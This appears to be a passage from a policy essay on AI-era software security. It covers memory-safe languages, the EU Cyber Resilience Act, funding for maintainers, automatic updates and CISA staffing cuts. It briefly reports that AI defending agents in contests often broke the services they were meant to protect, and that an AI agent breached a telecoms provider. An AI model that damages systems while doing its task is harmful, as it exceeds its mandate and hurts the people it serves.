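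Most everyday defence does not require approval, since anyone can use the public models to review code, patch known flaws and sort alerts. But approval can take too long when a defender urgently needs help with restricted work. A school that discovered an intruder on the first day of the PaperCut campaign and applied for Defense Access that evening could expect an answer in about two days, by which time the campaign was over.

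Organisations can avoid that delay by applying before they need the access, or by hiring an incident-response firm that already has approval for work on its clients' systems. Large companies have probably done both. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the government's 30-day review could also hold up new models for businesses that only use them. If general release were delayed by a month, companies whose defences depend on those models would be less protected than the vetted partners during that time.

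## Policies that reduce defensive work or pay for more of it

Besides giving defenders a head start, governments and companies can reduce the number of flaws that need handling or pay for more of the work. Preventing a flaw can take far less work than handling it. Suppose 10,000 organisations run the same program and each spends an hour installing one patch. Together they spend about five person-years, not counting the work of finding the flaw, writing the fix and cleaning up after break-ins. If one extra day of a developer's time would have prevented the flaw, that day would have saved all this work, but the developer's employer would have paid for it and pays for none of the patching.

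### Fewer new flaws

Many serious flaws are mistakes in handling memory, like the one Zeisberg reported in curl. Programmers who write in C or C++ manage memory themselves and sometimes get it wrong. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler (which turns source code into a working program) rejects most code that could mishandle memory.

The best measurements come from Android, Google's phone operating system. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Android contained about five million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw, fixed before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code.

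A rate based on a single flaw is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.1 per million lines. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to search it. But even if they have missed nine out of ten of its flaws and none in the older code, the older code would still have 500 times as many flaws per line.

Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google wrote very little code in Rust, a memory-safe language, before 2023, so other measures must explain part of the fall.

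Rust also saves reviewers' time, and human review limits how much AI tools can speed up fixing. At Google, Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, so a reviewer could handle about a third more of them. Developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size.

Rust does not remove every memory flaw. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers may do things the compiler cannot check. Rust's own standard library, which nearly all Rust programs use, also depends on unsafe code. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, November 2026) described several flaws that an AI scanning system at Microsoft had found in the library. Ordinary "safe" code could trigger some of them. Rust normally copies the library into each finished program, so developers have to rebuild a program to fix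 its copy.

Writing new code in Rust doesn't make the C code already running on servers any safer. The US government encouraged developers to move away from languages like C in a 2024 White House report and in 2025 guidance from the NSA and CISA. Researchers are trying to automate the translation of existing C code into Rust, and the *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) tests how well their tools work.

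In an encouraging early result, *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) translated interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language, and replayed attacks on known flaws against the new versions. None of the attacks on memory-safety flaws still corrupted memory. The Rust program ran normally, stopped with an error or, in some cases, ran out of memory or stack space. Two other flaws still let an attacker crash the program, which is much less serious than a takeover but can still put a website offline. Someone who understands the old program, usually an already overloaded maintainer, also has to check that the new one behaves the same way.

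The earlier example of a surge in discoveries, in which a project gained two new flaws a week and could fix four, shows how slowly prevention pays off. Suppose a safer language cuts the new flaws to one a week:

| | Two new flaws a week | One new flaw a week |
|---|---|---|
| Largest backlog | about 103 | about 92 |
| Week in which maintainers clear it | 87 | 62 |
| Lasting workload | 2 a week | 1 a week |

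The backlog at its worst hardly changes, because the old flaws cause it. Halving the number of new ones mainly helps afterwards.

Safer default settings work sooner because they reach every user who does nothing. For example, Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, puts guard areas around large blocks by default. In Google's one near-miss in Rust, an attack on the flaw would have hit a guard area and crashed the program instead of taking it over. Defaults can't protect people who change them, and stricter ones can make software slower or less convenient.

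Google pays to retrain its engineers and gets faster development in return, so it has its own reasons to switch programming languages. When a volunteer rewrites a C library for free, most of the benefit goes to strangers. A company that sells cheap cameras may gain nothing from rewriting its software, because buyers cannot see whether it is safe.

### Liability and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Software licences usually leave customers to bear the cost of flaws, and liability shifts some of that cost to the seller. A revised EU directive on defective products explicitly covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data, but companies can't claim for their own losses. A firm that spends a month recovering from a break-in therefore still bears the cost, unless its contract says otherwise.

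The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further because it sets duties before anything goes wrong. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based. Its duties begin at different times:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Report flaws that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | 11 September 2026, including for products already on sale |
| Sell products without known exploitable flaws and with safe default settings | 11 December 2027 |
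| Fix flaws "without delay" and test security regularly, normally for at least five years | 11 December 2027 |
| Report flaws in outside components to their maintainers, and share any fix | 11 December 2027 |
| List the main components of each product | 11 December 2027 |

As of December 2026, reporting is the only one of these duties in force. The others do not apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 unless the manufacturer later modifies them substantially, so old equipment will remain a problem for years.

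A manufacturer that learns of an attack on a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell affected users. The reports go through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) described the site as live on 14 September. Open-source stewards, such as foundations that support a project over the long term, also have reporting duties to the extent that they help develop a product (ENISA, *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026).

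Reporting should take little work overall. VulnCheck's count for the first half of 2026 suggests that attackers start using roughly a thousand flaws a year. If the reports on each flaw took one person a full working day, the total would be four or five person-years across the industry. It would be higher when many products share a flawed component. An attack on a flaw in libcurl could oblige hundreds of manufacturers to report it, and many of them would probably write to Stenberg's team with questions.

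A website that stores reports of unfixed flaws is also an obvious target for spies. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the national response team that receives a report may, in exceptional cases, delay sharing it with its counterparts in other countries.

The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article on fines does not apply until December 2027, so the reporting duty carries no EU fine for its first fifteen months. Open-source stewards are exempt from these fines, and small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

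### Whether the Act can keep up with AI

Mayoral-Vilches argued in July 2026 that AI had already overtaken the Act. The paper identifies four assumptions behind it:

- Finding flaws takes scarce human skill.
- A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day of sale.
- Attacks are rare enough to notice one by one.
- Fixes can keep pace with discoveries.

AI undermines the assumption about scarce skill, but the Act still works without it because manufacturers can deal with the most dangerous flaws first. The other three assumptions fail completely, according to the paper. A camera could pass every check, and a week later an attacker could use AI to find a hidden flaw in it for about $100. The camera's certificate would then mean little, but no new assessment would be required, because only a substantial change to the product triggers one and a better AI model is not a change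 to the product.

This is right about the certificate, but the law also requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessment up to date, test regularly, and immediately correct any product they have reason to believe no longer meets the requirements. No article says that people have to run the tests, so a manufacturer could comply by having an AI model test its products every night. The weak point is that the law doesn't say how often "regular" is, so a manufacturer could test once a year and argue that this was enough.

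The data on attacks do not support the paper's stronger claims either. The paper cites a study of 3,549 flaws with known exploits, in which the median time to an exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. If the study grouped flaws by year of publication, part of that fall is an artifact, because too little time has passed for a flaw published in 2025 to have a delay of 700 days. VulnCheck's median for flaws first attacked in early 2026 was 80 days, although that includes older flaws.

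Newly exploited flaws also remain few enough to report, at roughly a thousand a year. Constant automated probing would not by itself raise that number, because the Act counts a flaw as exploited only when reliable evidence shows that someone has used it to get into a system without permission. Some intrusions go unnoticed, as they did before AI.

Some fixes also still arrive before attacks. A PaperCut update that installed automatically within three days would have protected all of that campaign's victims. The argument is much stronger for products that cannot update quickly, such as firewalls that contain PHP or robots that need a new safety check after each change. It also holds for flaws that attackers find first, because no patch exists for them.

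The paper proposes continuous certification, with AI agents defending each product and retesting it against the latest attacks. In its own trial on two robots, adding such a defender cut the share of goals the attacker achieved from 79% to 14% on a humanoid and from 75% to 8% on a lawn mower. The paper describes the defender's timings as illustrative. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which makes AI security agents like those the paper recommends. In the 23 matches described earlier, defending agents often broke the services they were meant to protect, and an agent that changes the settings of a walking robot could do more harm.

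The same paper makes a more modest and more convincing recommendation that regulators should judge manufacturers by how well they prioritize fixes, and should accept AI testing as a way of meeting the Act's requirements. The Act's larger weakness is that it adds work without adding people to do it. A manufacturer with five engineers and 300 confirmed flaws cannot fix them all "without delay", whether it tests once a year or every night.

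Manufacturers will pay for the Act and pass the cost on to customers through higher prices. Buyers outside Europe will probably benefit for free, since selling one version of a product everywhere is often cheaper. Volunteers will also benefit, because a company that fixes a flaw in their code will have to offer them the fix.

### Paying for fixes

The most direct way to get more fixes is to pay maintainers for their time. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, works on this with Alpha-Omega, a project that funds security work at important open-source projects. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it gave a combined $2.5 million to OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It promised partners model credits worth up to 25 times that $4 million total.

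The $4 million would pay about 31 people for a year at the median American analyst's salary, before taxes and overheads. Fixing the serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had found in open-source code by May would take between 19 and 150 person-years, or $2.5 million to $19 million at the same salary. The donations might therefore have covered all of this work or only a fifth of it. Even $19 million is a small sum for the companies that build their products on this code.

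No disclosure record shows which patches the money paid for, or how many maintainers would have finished without it.

Funding helps most when it pays for more hours from people who already know the code. The imaginary team of seven, each giving ten hours a week, can handle seven reports a week and receives nine. If a donor paid two of them to work full time on reports, the team would have 130 hours a week instead of 70, enough for 13 reports. The extra hours would cost less than $200,000 a year at the analyst's salary, and nobody would have to spend years learning the code. But some volunteers would refuse because they like their current jobs or don't want to leave a permanent post for a one-year grant.

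Finders can help for even less by checking each report before they send it and including a patch. Maintainers still have to review the patch, but one that a company already runs in its own products has been tested in real use. The Act's rule on sharing fixes could therefore help maintainers, although it does not apply for another year.

Companies that use open-source software gain most from all of this, but each can leave the others to pay for it. A company that pays for curl's security also protects its competitors, which may be part of why Stenberg recorded no new customers when the project stopped taking reports for a month.

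### Faster installation

Automatic updates save labour on installation, the step that every user has to repeat. In the earlier calculation, a 26-week head start let maintainers close 460 flaws in time when installation took six weeks. If installation took one week, the same number of maintainers could close 575, a quarter more. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers, where practical, to turn on automatic security updates by default and let users postpone or refuse them.

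The main danger of fast updates is that a bad one also reaches everyone quickly. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Vendors can catch many such mistakes by sending each update to a small share of machines first, which delays it for the rest by a day or so. Hospitals and factories may still have good reasons to test for longer.

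Old systems that no longer receive updates need to be replaced, and AI makes them more dangerous. The Hacker News' *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (2026) describes an AI agent that broke into a European telecoms provider and targeted 13 companies hosted on the provider's systems. The agent was equipped to exploit at least 18 other known flaws, twelve of them catalogued before 2026, including one from 2013. A human attacker might not have bothered to learn how to exploit a 13-year-old flaw, but an agent can try it with almost no effort. Replacing old equipment is expensive, and owners tend to wait until it breaks. The Act will help future buyers plan by requiring manufacturers to state when support ends.

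Deadlines are the American government's main tool. When CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of those under attack, federal agencies get a date by which to fix it. For the Cisco flaw that the agent used, the dates were:

- August: Cisco released the patch.
- 10 November: CISA listed the flaw.
- 24 November: the deadline for federal agencies.

In October, agencies had three days to deal with the PHP flaws. Such a deadline cannot protect the earliest victims, because it starts only after someone notices an attack. It also binds only federal agencies, so it did not apply to the telecoms provider in Europe.

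A deadline changes the order of the work but not the amount. The IT department described earlier installs ten patches a week and has 80 waiting, so each waits eight weeks. If one patch in ten gets a deadline and goes to the front, the others wait almost nine weeks. If half of them get deadlines, the rest wait sixteen weeks. Urgent patches often take extra effort too, such as weekend work. If the one urgent patch a week took 50% longer than an ordinary one, the department would fall behind by one patch every two weeks. Deadlines therefore help when they apply to a few well-chosen patches, but applying them to more requires extra staff or better tools.

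Some organisations use temporary protections until they can patch. Becky Palmer, security chief at the insurer National Life Group, says that when her team cannot patch a system at once, it blocks the known attack at the firewall, limits who can reach the system, and watches it more closely (Zorz, 2026, *National Life Group CISO expects more vulnerabilities in six months*). This can work against AI agents, as when a web firewall stopped the PaperCut attacker's agents at one target. But someone has to set up each block and remember to install the patch later.

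Installing a patch takes up the system owner's staff time and occasionally breaks a machine. The vendor that introduced the flaw usually pays nothing for this work, so it has little reason to make patches easy to install. Automatic updates partly correct this by shifting the work to the vendor.

### Defence shared between organisations

Small organisations can share defenders that none of them could afford alone. Watching alerts around the clock takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40. At the median American salary for the job, five defenders cost about $646,000 a year, or about $3,200 for each of 200 member organisations. Commercial providers sell a similar service.

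Sharing a centre saves money because its members rarely need help at the same time, but an AI-run campaign can make them need it at once. Nearly half of the systems in the PaperCut campaign belonged to education bodies, so a centre that served only schools would have faced most of its emergencies on the same day. Centres would cope better if they had a mix of members or an agreement to borrow staff from each other.

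Governments can offer free shared security services. CISA scans the internet-facing systems of American public bodies and utilities on request, and its regional staff advise them in person. It has had far fewer people to do this since early 2025. Geller (2025), in *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*, reported that roughly 1,000 had left by June. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves state and local governments, lost its federal funding that autumn and began charging its members.

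CISA has only started to recover from its staffing cuts. In June 2026, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, was asking whether the cuts had harmed the agency's help for states (DiMolfetta, 2026). In August, other Democrats in Congress asked GAO to investigate, writing that little was known about how the agency had replaced the lost knowledge (Greig, 2026).

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, had planned to hire about 300 people. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that about 250 candidates were waiting for security clearance by September, with priority going to operational teams and regional staff. If all 300 arrive, they will replace less than a third of those who left, and they will need time to match the people they replace.

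The administration's proposed 2027 budget would then cut the agency by another $700 million, which could mean 900 more layoffs, according to Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*. Even with the new hires, the cut would leave CISA with roughly half the staff it had at the start of 2025. Congress decides the final budget, and for 2026 it gave the CyberCorps scholarships almost three times what the administration had requested.

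CISA also pays for the CVE catalogue, which the non-profit MITRE runs. In April 2025, MITRE's contract came within a day of lapsing before CISA extended it by eleven months, and the catalogue kept running after the extension ended. Many software companies and security firms can assign CVE numbers themselves, so the numbering system can handle a large number of flaws fairly well.

Scoring them is harder, because NIST's staff do much of it centrally. The Cloud Security Alliance reported in June 2026 that submissions to NIST's database had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that NIST could now add details only to the highest-risk entries. If a thousand organisations each assess the same 50 unscored flaws a week, at ten minutes per flaw, they use a thousand working days a week on work that one NIST analyst could do for all of them in a day.

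American taxpayers fund the vulnerability catalogue and severity scores, which defenders everywhere use for free. The funding is easy to cut because most of the people who would notice do not vote in American elections. ENISA now runs a European vulnerability database, which gives defenders a partial fallback. The agencies would need to divide the entries between them to avoid scoring every flaw twice.
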